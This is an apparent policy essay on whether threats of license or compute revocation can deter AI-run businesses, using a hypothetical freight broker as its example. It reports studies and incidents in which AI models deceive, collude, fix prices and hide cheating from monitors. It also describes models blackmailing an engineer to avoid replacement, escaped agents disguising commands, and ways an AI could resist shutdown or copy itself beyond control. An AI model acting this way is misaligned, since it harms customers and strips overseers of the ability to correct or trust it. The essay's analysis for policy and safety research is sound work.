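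1. An authority writes a license that states how much work the chip may do and which chip it is for, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that nobody can change.
3. While the chip works, a meter counts its arithmetic operations, the data it moves, the energy it uses or some other measure of activity. Modern AI chips already track many of these.
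4. When the chip has used up its allowance, it shuts down or slows until its operator installs a new license.

The authority revokes permission by not issuing the next license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the only reliable kind of remote off switch. A chip's owner can block an order to stop from reaching it, but a chip that needs regular permission stops if no new license arrives.

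A license that permits a fixed number of operations can take a long time to run out. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and is licensed for 2.6 × 10^21 operations. The license would last 30 days at full speed, but 300 days at a tenth of that speed. If the authority discovered fraud on the second day, a chip running at the slower speed could keep working for most of a year. Petrie and colleagues suggest licenses with a time limit, which would avoid this. A shorter limit makes revocation quicker, but it also means more renewals, and a fault at the issuing office could stop compliant data centers.

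In Petrie and colleagues' own design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This processor would see everything going into and out of the chip and could block work that broke the rules. One rule might be that very large training runs need a license, which a developer would get by passing an audit. The owner would have to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working, so the authorities could change the rules as AI changed.

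Whoever issued the licenses could shut down a data center and lose almost nothing by doing so. Petrie and colleagues suggest two protections against abuse of this power. A license could require signatures from a majority of a group of governments, or a chip without a license could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" of work that is always allowed. The baseline might allow any work on a small group of chips, as well as the running of popular models that the authorities had approved as safe.

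The baseline would make sense for controlling the development of dangerous models, but it would exempt Larkfield, a freight broker whose AI runs on a popular model. Petrie and colleagues think that most chips used to run finished models might need no license under such a scheme. They also say that flexHEGs could feasibly govern only the frontier of AI, and Larkfield's business is far from that frontier.

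### What engineers have built so far

Chips can already check for permission, which is part of what a revocable permit would need. Many personal computers won't start if the software that controls their hardware lacks a valid signature, and Intel has sold server chips with features that customers unlock by buying a license. But Intel's customers wanted the features and had agreed to pay for them, whereas a government license would have to work on owners who wanted to get around it.

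Nobody has put a complete licensing system of this kind on AI chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the research as "nascent". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that secure cryptographic functions on AI chips would take one to three years to develop, and that chips designed to reveal tampering would take one to five. Many AI chips can already perform the cryptography, but it is unclear how well they would resist a determined owner.

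Chips already in use are a larger problem. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), most high-performance chips seem to be designed without important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break them. If the security features proved faulty, fixing them might mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they expect early versions to sacrifice some security and support only simpler rules.

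Congress is considering a simpler requirement. The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose among methods such as periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location. In mid-November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the act in the annual defense bill.

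The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and they were talking about locating chips, which is easier than preventing a chip from working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. That bill would come closer than any American bill so far to the chip license described above.

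### Checking who rents the chips

Even a perfect chip license would not single out Larkfield, because the license would belong to the cloud company, whose chips serve many customers. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a flexHEG could not identify who ultimately benefits from its work. If the authorities refused to renew the cloud company's licenses because of Larkfield's fraud, they would shut down its honest customers too. To stop only Larkfield, they would need the cloud company to close Larkfield's account, which requires the cloud company to know who its customers are.

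Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the first detailed case for such checks in October 2023. They proposed that the U.S. government make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to develop frontier models, as banks must identify their depositors. One advantage they saw over restricting chip sales is that a cloud company can suspend access at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once it is sold.

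In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind, but only for foreign customers. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to set up customer identification programs, and let the department restrict access for people engaged in malicious cyber activity, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since.

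Current rules regulate cloud computing through export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that from 2009 BIS held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore lawfully rent one in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

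According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading model of 2023, would reach it. The rule also applies to data centers that take on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

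That last provision is a threat to withhold compute, and it may well influence cloud companies that need new chips every year. But the rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid it by behaving well. An earlier export rule, in the Federal Register (2026), makes "rigorous" identity checks a condition of some chip sales to China, again to keep out forbidden users. None of these measures would require a cloud company to identify an American freight broker or close its account for fraud.

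### When a laboratory cuts off a customer

Larkfield's API credential is a more precise target, because the laboratory can cancel it without affecting anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic's terms already allow them to suspend customers who break their usage policies, which forbid fraud. Either company could cut off Larkfield for cheating truckers without waiting for a regulator.

The laboratory may also be better placed than FMCSA to notice fraud. FMCSA learns of a fraud when truckers complain, but every decision Larkfield's AI makes passes through the laboratory's computers. Automated checks there could look for signs that the AI was booking trucks it did not intend to pay for. However, the laboratory has less reason to look, because Larkfield is a paying customer and the victims are not.

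It is hard to tell how likely a customer is to be caught. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its policies, including scammers and covert propaganda operations. But the probability of punishment, p, also depends on how many offenders were missed, which this count doesn't include. Propaganda networks are also a poor guide to how a laboratory would treat a profitable business that cheats occasionally.

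AI laboratories sometimes cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. In June 2025, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, which made a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Kaplan thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The OpenAI deal fell through, and Windsurf got Claude back in July after Cognition bought the company.

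Later that summer Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own API access. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and it said OpenAI's staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI answered that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. In this case Anthropic did accuse the customer of breaking a rule, but the rule protected Anthropic's business rather than the public. Losing access probably did OpenAI little harm, since it had its own models.

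Cutting off model access for commercial reasons weakens deterrence in the same way as a regulator's mistakes. If Larkfield might lose its model because the laboratory disliked its new owner or had run short of chips, staying honest would do less to protect its access. A laboratory could also use the threat of a cutoff to demand higher prices, much as an employer could misuse a worker's deposit. A customer that loses its API credential has only the remedies in its contract, whereas it could usually demand a hearing if it lost a government license.

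### What Larkfield loses if it can switch

Larkfield needs a model to earn any of its $12 million a year, so each week without one would cost it about $230,000. If it could switch to a competing laboratory's model within a week, and testing the new model and rewriting its instructions cost another $200,000, being cut off would cost Larkfield about $430,000.

A 30 percent chance of being cut off would deter gains of up to about $130,000, which would not protect the truckers' $925,000. Even certain detection would not be enough, because the firm would lose less from being cut off than it would gain from the theft.

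A week is a guess, but Windsurf's experience suggests that switching can be fast. The company removed free-plan users' direct access to the affected Claude models and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reports that Windsurf quickly found other suppliers of the older Claude models but still lacked the new Claude 4. Larkfield would probably find switching easier because truckers don't care which model offers them a load, while Windsurf's customers chose particular models by name.

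Moving to another cloud company may also get cheaper. From January 12, 2027, cloud companies in the European Union can no longer charge customers for switching (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). This should help customers get better prices, but it also reduces what a dishonest customer loses when its cloud company closes its account.

The table compares this with slower switching and with bans that several suppliers enforce together. The chance of being cut off is 30 percent in every row, and the last three rows leave out the cost of switching.

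| What happens after Larkfield is cut off | What it loses | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| It switches supplier in a week | $230,000 in profit + $200,000 = $430,000 | About $130,000 |
| It switches supplier in three months | $3 million + $200,000 = $3.2 million | $960,000 |
| Every supplier refuses it for five years | About $44 million | About $13 million |
| Every supplier refuses it permanently | $108 million | About $32 million |
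| Every supplier refuses it permanently, but it can earn $9 million a year with a model it runs itself | $27 million | About $8 million |

The threat would protect the truckers only if switching took at least about three months. A permanent ban by every supplier would deter more than the loss of the broker's permit, which deters gains of up to $27 million, because Larkfield could not fall back on selling software either. But if the owner could hire people to run the business instead, and they could earn $4 million a year, the ban would cost the owner $72 million and deter gains of up to about $22 million.

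Having several suppliers also gives Larkfield several chances to cheat. If five laboratories sell suitable models and each bans only the customers it catches itself, Larkfield can be banned by four of them and stay in business. It would therefore have little reason to be honest until it was down to its last supplier.

### A shared ban list

The obvious remedy is for suppliers to tell each other whom they have banned. Payment processors already do this. When a processor drops a merchant for fraud, it adds the merchant and its main owners to a Mastercard database called MATCH. Other processors check the database before they accept a new merchant, and an entry normally stays for five years. An AI suppliers' list could likewise name owners as well as companies, so that Larkfield's owner could not return the next day with a new company. Identifiers for AI agents might help, but a list of owners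 would be useful without them.

A voluntary list would be hard to maintain, because a laboratory that ignored it could sell to every customer the others had turned away. Competitors that agree to refuse someone's business may also violate antitrust law. A government could solve both problems by running the list itself and requiring suppliers to follow it, as the U.S. Treasury does with its sanctions list. Access to models would then effectively be a license, and customers would need a way to challenge being listed.

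Challenges matter because a mistake on a shared list is expensive. An honest Larkfield would lose $430,000 if a single laboratory wrongly cut it off, but $108 million if a shared list wrongly banned it for good. Mistakes would also weaken the deterrent. If an honest Larkfield had a 2 percent chance each year of being listed by error, the largest gain the permanent ban could deter would fall from about $32 million to about $26 million.

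A list of models rather than customers would cut off honest firms along with Larkfield, much as every customer of two models lost access in June 2026.

### Models and chips outside anyone's control

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, weaken all of these threats. The developer has no credential to cancel and cannot recall the copies. A firm that runs such a model on rented chips still depends on its cloud company, but one that owns its chips depends on neither a cloud company nor a developer.

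The last row of the table shows that some of the deterrent would survive. If the best model Larkfield could run for itself earned it $9 million a year instead of $12 million, a ban by every supplier would still cost it $27 million, which is more than enough to protect the truckers. But the deterrent depends on the difference in profit between the two models. Once that difference fell below about $343,000 a year, or 3 percent of Larkfield's profit, stealing the $925,000 would be worth the risk. Freight broking may reach that point sooner than harder work, because a model a year behind the frontier may negotiate freight rates almost as well as the newest one.

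Chip licenses would not close the gap soon. Most chips now in use have no licensing mechanism, and their owners could keep running them for years after new chips had one. Petrie and colleagues regard restrictions on small-scale computing as largely futile, since people determined to do harm could nearly always find some unrestricted chips. A large training run needs many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but running one freight broker might take only a few.

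But buying chips would give Larkfield something else to lose. If it bought $2 million of chips, a court could seize them to pay the truckers. A 30 percent chance of losing them would deter misconduct worth up to $600,000 to the firm, more than four times as much as the threat of being cut off by a single supplier would.

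## Would an AI manager be moved by the threat?

An AI manager has reason to avoid losing its firm's license only if the loss would interfere with its goals. In one set of simulations, warnings, fines and suspensions sharply reduced collusion between AI systems that were trying to maximize profit. In another, penalties made no visible difference to an AI instructed to stir up conflict. No experiment so far appears to have used the loss of a license as the penalty, so any conclusion about licenses has to be inferred from other punishments.

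### What the AI has to want and believe

The deterrence condition, G ≤ pV, treats a firm as a single actor that counts its own future profits. But at Larkfield Freight the AI makes the decisions and the owner gets the profits. The threat of revocation can restrain the AI itself only if four premises hold:

- The AI values the firm's future. It gives weight to the commissions Larkfield would earn next year as well as this week's.
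- It expects to share in that future. An AI has no salary or shares, so this means that it expects to go on running the firm, or expects the next manager to pursue the same goals.
- It believes the threat. It knows the rule, thinks FMCSA may well catch it, and doesn't take the whole situation for a test.
- It can refrain. If training has made late payment a habit, or the AI doesn't recognize what it is doing as fraud, it will carry on even when fraud is a bad bet.

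Human managers can fail these tests too, as Arthur Andersen's partner on the Enron account probably did.

The threat shrinks quickly when the AI cares about only part of the firm's future. The table assumes, as before, that the permit is worth $10 million a year to Larkfield and that cheating carries a 30 percent chance of revocation.

| What the AI cares about | What it loses if FMCSA revokes the permit | Largest gain deterred |
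|---|---|---|
| All of Larkfield's future profits | $90 million | $27 million |
| This quarter's profit, with revocation halfway through | $1.25 million | $375,000 |
| Profit until its replacement next month | At most $833,000 | At most $250,000 |
| Something unrelated to Larkfield's survival | Nothing | Nothing |

An AI that wants only this quarter's profit would keep the truckers' $925,000. The owner could train it on longer-run results, but those take years to arrive, while a quarter's profit is easy to measure. Training an AI on quarterly profit doesn't guarantee that it will want that profit, either. It may instead pick up habits that were rewarded in training, and it may be unable to stop when they become risky.

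The AI due for replacement is harder to judge. If it wants Larkfield to do well under any manager, it will protect the permit to the last day. If it cares only about results under its own management, it has at most a month's profit to lose, and FMCSA probably wouldn't finish a fraud case in a month. Laboratories retire models often and usually announce the date in advance, so a broker with decades of business ahead of it could have a manager in its last month every year or so.

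No franchise value, however large, would deter an AI that doesn't care whether Larkfield survives. Such an AI might just carry out each instruction as it comes. It could be honest or it could steal, but the risk of losing the license wouldn't affect which it did.

Even if the threat doesn't influence the AI directly, the owner still has $90 million to lose. The owner may respond by choosing a different model, setting longer-term goals or capping the firm's unpaid bills. Any of these changes would protect truckers. But the owner has to know what the AI is doing for this to work, and Larkfield's owner only reads a monthly summary.

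### Fines that worked

An early experiment suggested that language models respond to the risk of getting caught. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and two colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm that needed better results. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger. It usually traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. When the researchers described a higher risk of getting caught, it used the tip less often. GPT-4 is long out of date, though, and it was responding to a described risk, without having been punished.

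In a newer experiment, the penalties cost AI-run firms money. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which two such firms sell the same two goods. In each round, each firm decides how much of each good to make, and the price of a good falls as its total supply rises. The firms can keep prices high by dividing the market, with each making mostly a different good. In a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, AI-run firms settled into this arrangement without exchanging messages.

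The new study tested three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each against copies of itself and against the others. It compared a market without rules, one where the firms' instructions banned collusion, and one where a program punished it. The program tracked each firm's output and market share. It began with a warning and then imposed fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm, forcing its production to zero for a fixed period such as five rounds. A firm that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines.

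| Rules | Runs with severe collusion (of 90) | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban | 44% | 3.0 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 6% | 1.8 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, they colluded more with the ban than without it. The penalties reduced collusion for every model and every pairing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the penalties around the condition that the chance of a penalty times its size should be at least the extra profit from colluding, which is much like G ≤ pV.

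Suspension was the closest any of these experiments came to revoking a license. We cannot tell how much it contributed, because the program suspended firms only 12 times, compared with 427 fines. It blocked another 244 suspensions because the collusion had not gone on long enough. Suspended firms also came back automatically. Lin and colleagues had not told their AI firms when the game would end. If the replication also withheld this, as seems likely, its firms could not plan for a last round either.

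The results may also overstate how honest the firms became. The program looked for concentrated markets and specialized firms, and the researchers used the same two signs to score collusion. A firm could have lowered its score by learning to avoid these signs, without competing any harder. Total profits fell by about 16 percent, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines accounted for some of that drop.

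Larkfield would face a much slower and less certain penalty than the simulated firms did. Those firms got a notice of their status every round, and the first penalty typically took effect around the fifth. FMCSA would probably take months to build a case, and it might never learn of the fraud.

### An offender that ignored its penalties

Penalties had much less effect in a simulated town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten AI agents, all running on a Grok model, in a town where they could work, talk, vote and pass laws. The agents could also punch, intimidate and steal from each other, or set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and the system punished the offender as soon as a report was proven.

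The researchers compared two standards of proof. Under the first, a report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales, Australia, clear up the kind of crime reported. Under the second, every action left a signed record, so any accurate report was certain to succeed. When agents could file reports from anywhere in town, 42 percent of reports succeeded under the first standard and 92 percent under the second. Over five runs of each, agents committed 154 crimes under the first standard and 118 under the second.

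But after 49 of the 57 punishments, the same agent committed another crime, typically within one hour of game time. Most of the other eight came too close to the end of the run for the agent to reoffend. A single agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments. It had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict," and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a setback, so punishment was close to a reward for it.

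The other nine agents may have responded more to enforcement. In an earlier set of runs, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when reports succeeded at the Australian rates and 9 when proof was certain. These numbers are small, and the runs varied widely. Victims reported few crimes, so the agents may have been reacting more to being told about the enforcement in their prompt than to any punishment they saw.

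The two studies are consistent if a penalty works only when it takes away what the AI wants. The firms in the simulated market wanted profit, and the fines took it. Larkfield's AI would probably be more like those firms than like Anchor, since an owner who wants commissions has no reason to ask for fistfights. But if the owner gave it a target such as the number of loads booked, it might pursue that target even at the risk of losing the permit.

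Blocking crimes worked better than punishing them. When a program blocked every attempted crime before it took effect, no crimes occurred in any run, regardless of Anchor's goals. This approach, called incapacitation, succeeds almost by definition when a program can recognize the forbidden act in advance. A program can recognize a punch in a game but would have more trouble recognizing a freight booking that the AI doesn't intend to pay for. The three researchers who ran the study also designed the system of rules that blocked the crimes, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

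In another part of the study, agents kept reporting crimes to a corrupt authority that never upheld their complaints. The honest organizations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although crimes against them only doubled. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to give up. If AI managers are equally slow to learn from experience how enforcement works, a regulator that starts catching more fraud may need to tell them that it is doing so.

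### Vending machines without a regulator

Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shop and café, also tests models in a simulated business where misconduct carries no real penalty. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and is instructed that only its balance at the end of the year counts. Later earnings don't count, so the model would lose nothing if a threat to close the business on the last day were carried out.

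In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they use pseudonyms. Some have also been threatened with shutdown. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, quotes a prompt under which only the most profitable agents would continue after a year and "the others will be shut down." This threat is nearly the reverse of license revocation, because an AI risks closure for earning too little, not for cheating. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in this competition, made a competitor depend on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. There was no comparison group without the threat, so it is unclear whether the prompt caused this.

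In a summer 2026 contest, the models all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The models could complain to management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that every complaint got the same automated reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon."

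AI models' written reasoning gives some evidence of whether they would take a real penalty seriously. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether competitors could report it for fixing prices. It noticed a tool for reporting unfair behavior but found no rule against its plan, then joined the price-fixing agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. In another case it turned down a price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules." Andon Labs concluded that when the model behaved well, it seemed to do so from fear of the consequences rather than on ethical grounds. A licensing agency could hope to deter such a model if its written reasoning reflects what drives its decisions.

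Claude Fable 5's behavior was harder to interpret. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model joined price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, since price-fixing is harder to spot than fraud. If so, it would respond to p, the chance of detection and punishment, and would cheat where p was low.

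Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of a simulation. These tests may underestimate how well a real threat would work, because a model that doesn't believe the customers are real is unlikely to believe the regulator is, and because the testers never punished anyone.

Andon Labs could test the threat of revocation with fairly small changes to the simulation. It could run the simulation for several years, give each machine a permit, and have an inspector revoke the permit for fraud. It could then vary the chance of inspection and the number of years left to measure whether the models cheat less when they have more to lose.

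### When one act is worth more than the future

Even an AI that satisfies all four premises may cheat if a single act is worth more to it than everything it could earn honestly. This endgame argument is the most serious objection to relying on franchise value. The threat weakened for Larkfield because it was due to close in two years. Here the threat may fail even if the AI has a long and valuable future, because the AI values the single act more.

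Suppose Larkfield begins holding its customers' money and accumulates $200 million. That is more than twice what the permit is worth, so even certain revocation would not deter the AI from stealing it. If the AI could also copy itself onto chips that no government controls, it would need neither the permit nor Larkfield. Future penalties would no longer reach it, whereas a human thief who flees abroad is still one person whom the police may eventually arrest.

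The argument gets stronger as models become more capable, because they will find more ways to make a large gain or escape enforcement. An AI running a bank or a data center full of chips would also have more of these chances than one running a freight brokerage, which offers few.

A failing firm has little future left to protect, so even a modest gain can outweigh the loss of its license. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small AI-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure could change which tools the AI used to recover its losses, and the options available were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. The Texas thrifts that gambled after the property crash were in a similar position. A regulator should therefore watch an AI-run firm most closely when it is losing money, because the threat to its license is weakest then.

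The usual reply to the endgame argument is that most business misconduct is small and repeated, and gains too little to let the offender escape the law. In the vending simulations, for example, models invented competing price quotes, refused refunds and kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for.

Repetition also makes small frauds easier to deter. Suppose Larkfield could cheat one trucker out of $20,000 each week, and each fraud had only a 1 percent chance of leading to the loss of its permit. A year of weekly frauds would bring in about $1 million, but the chance of losing the permit would be about 41 percent. The expected loss would be roughly $37 million, far more than the gain. Even a single fraud wouldn't pay, since the expected loss would be 1 percent of $90 million, or $900,000.

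This reply is right that the threat can be useful against everyday fraud, but the threat doesn't make a large theft any less attractive. An AI planning one would also have good reason to treat truckers well until it acted, so years of good conduct would not prove that it was safe, and might even lead customers to trust it with more money.

Regulators have more control over how much a firm could steal than over how much its license is worth. If FMCSA limited how much of other people's money Larkfield could hold at once, say to $20 million, the largest possible theft would be smaller than the $27 million that the threat can deter.

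### How the threat can backfire

A penalty for getting caught gives an AI a reason to cheat less, but also a reason to hide its cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, worked out when training an AI with penalties leads it to hide its cheating. In the model, an AI faces some tasks it can't solve honestly. It can give up, cheat openly, or conceal its cheating, which takes a little more effort but is harder to detect. The penalty is that detected cheating earns no reward.

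For example, let the reward be 1, and let cheating cost 0.05 and hiding it another 0.05. If the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of hidden cheating, then on average:

- Open cheating earns 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05.
- Hidden cheating earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60.
- Giving up earns nothing.

Without the penalty, open cheating would have earned 0.95 and hidden cheating 0.90, so the AI would have had no reason to hide it. With the penalty, training favors hidden cheating, and the developer may see fewer violations and conclude that the problem is solved. To stop the cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 90 percent of hidden cases. Adding a fine on top of the lost reward makes hiding even more attractive relative to cheating openly. A large enough fine can stop hidden cheating, but only if the monitor flags it more often than it flags honest work.

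There is some evidence that penalizing a model for cheating can teach it to hide its intent. Hochberg cites an experiment in which a second model monitored a reasoning model and triggered a penalty whenever it caught the reasoning model cheating. After long training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the escaped agents wrongly believed that someone would audit their transcripts, and they disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its own monitors use. The incident also doesn't show that training had taught the agents to hide.

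Hochberg's model is about penalties during training, but a license can create a similar incentive. Suppose Larkfield could gain $10 million from a fraud with a 30 percent chance of revocation. The expected loss is $27 million, so the fraud would be unprofitable. If spending $500,000 on convincing fake delivery records cut the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss would fall to $9 million and the fraud would become profitable. A firm with a more valuable permit has reason to spend more on hiding fraud. Revocation could also shape the whole industry as training shapes a model. If FMCSA closes the brokers it catches, the remaining brokers will be those that are honest and those that hide fraud well, and new owners may copy either kind.

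Hochberg examined two remedies that don't always favor hiding. A developer can remove the reward for cheating, for instance by fixing the flaw that makes it possible. The freight equivalent is an account that only truckers can draw from. A developer can also reward the AI for honestly reporting that it can't do a task. Similarly, FMCSA could suspend a broker for a month instead of revoking its permit if the broker reported its own fraud and repaid the truckers. A month's suspension would cost Larkfield about $833,000, compared with an expected loss of $9 million if it hid the fraud and faced a 10 percent chance of revocation. But if the terms were too generous, Larkfield could cheat and then confess whenever it seemed likely to be caught.

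An AI may also attack whoever could trigger the penalty. In the simulated town, where victims could report from anywhere, 32 of the 272 crimes were against agents who had reported a crime. Larkfield's AI could retaliate against a trucker who complains to FMCSA by never offering them another load, which would be legally harder to prove.

The best-known evidence of an AI resisting a threat comes from Anthropic. In one test, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer," according to Anthropic, as quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*. In a 2025 study also called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic then tested 16 leading models from several developers in invented companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send emails without approval.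 According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), either a threat to the model's continued operation or a conflict between its goal and the company's plans could trigger harmful behavior.

According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* report, models from every developer took harmful actions in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The scenarios artificially left no harmless way out, so they show that models can behave like this but are weak evidence of how often they would in a real company. Anthropic's later models have mostly refused to blackmail anyone in such tests. However, they have also become better at recognizing tests, and the scenario is now famous, so their refusals are weaker evidence than they would be if the models believed the situation was real.

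For an AI-run firm, revocation could mean that the owner shuts the AI down. An AI that wanted to keep running might threaten a witness, mislead an inspector or move itself to another computer. Unfortunately, much the same traits that would let the threat deter an AI also make it likely to resist. An AI that values Larkfield's future and expects to share in it may behave well to keep the permit, but it may also resist losing it. An AI that cares about neither Larkfield's future nor its own share in it would let an inspector close the firm, but the threat of closure would not deter it from breaking the rules.

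The two traits can be separated to some extent. An AI could value Larkfield's lawful profits without caring whether it is the one that earns them. The prospect of revocation would still deter it, since revocation destroys those profits, but it would have no reason to resist being replaced by another AI. Nobody has shown how to train this combination reliably.

### Does a well-trained AI need a threat?

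Another view is that developers should train AI managers to be honest rather than try to frighten them. A model that refuses to cheat whether or not anyone is watching doesn't need franchise value to deter it, has nothing to hide and doesn't become dangerous in its last month. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion in the vending simulation, it wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains" and didn't mention the chance of being reported.

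An AI manager can be honest without giving up much profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average in the single-player results, at $15,515.

But the same tests show how uneven training can be. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, yet it lied to its suppliers. In one email it claimed that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol, from the same company as Astra, also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had billed it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. An official could not assume that a firm was honest just because it used a leading model.

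Good training by the laboratory also doesn't constrain the owner, who chooses the model and writes its instructions. An owner who wanted to cheat truckers could pick a model that lies readily, or retrain an open one. The threat of revocation can deter that owner even when it wouldn't influence the AI.

The threat could also influence owners who have no wish to cheat but don't much care which model they use. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. After those fees, Astra comes out ahead by less than $400 (about $14,700 to $14,300), and a small price cut could make Sol the better buy. For an owner with a valuable license to lose, the difference in honesty would matter much more than the difference in price.

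## Would a government carry out the threat?

In June 2026 the U.S. government made Anthropic, a leading AI company, withdraw its best model within hours. But the government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and officials would probably find it much harder to close a firm permanently once many people depended on it. Anthropic is also run by people, and officials did not accuse it of fraud, so any lesson for AI-run firms is an inference.

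### Eighteen days in June

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered after a classified test of their hacking abilities. Nothing in the order's section on the framework authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

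A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to vetted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

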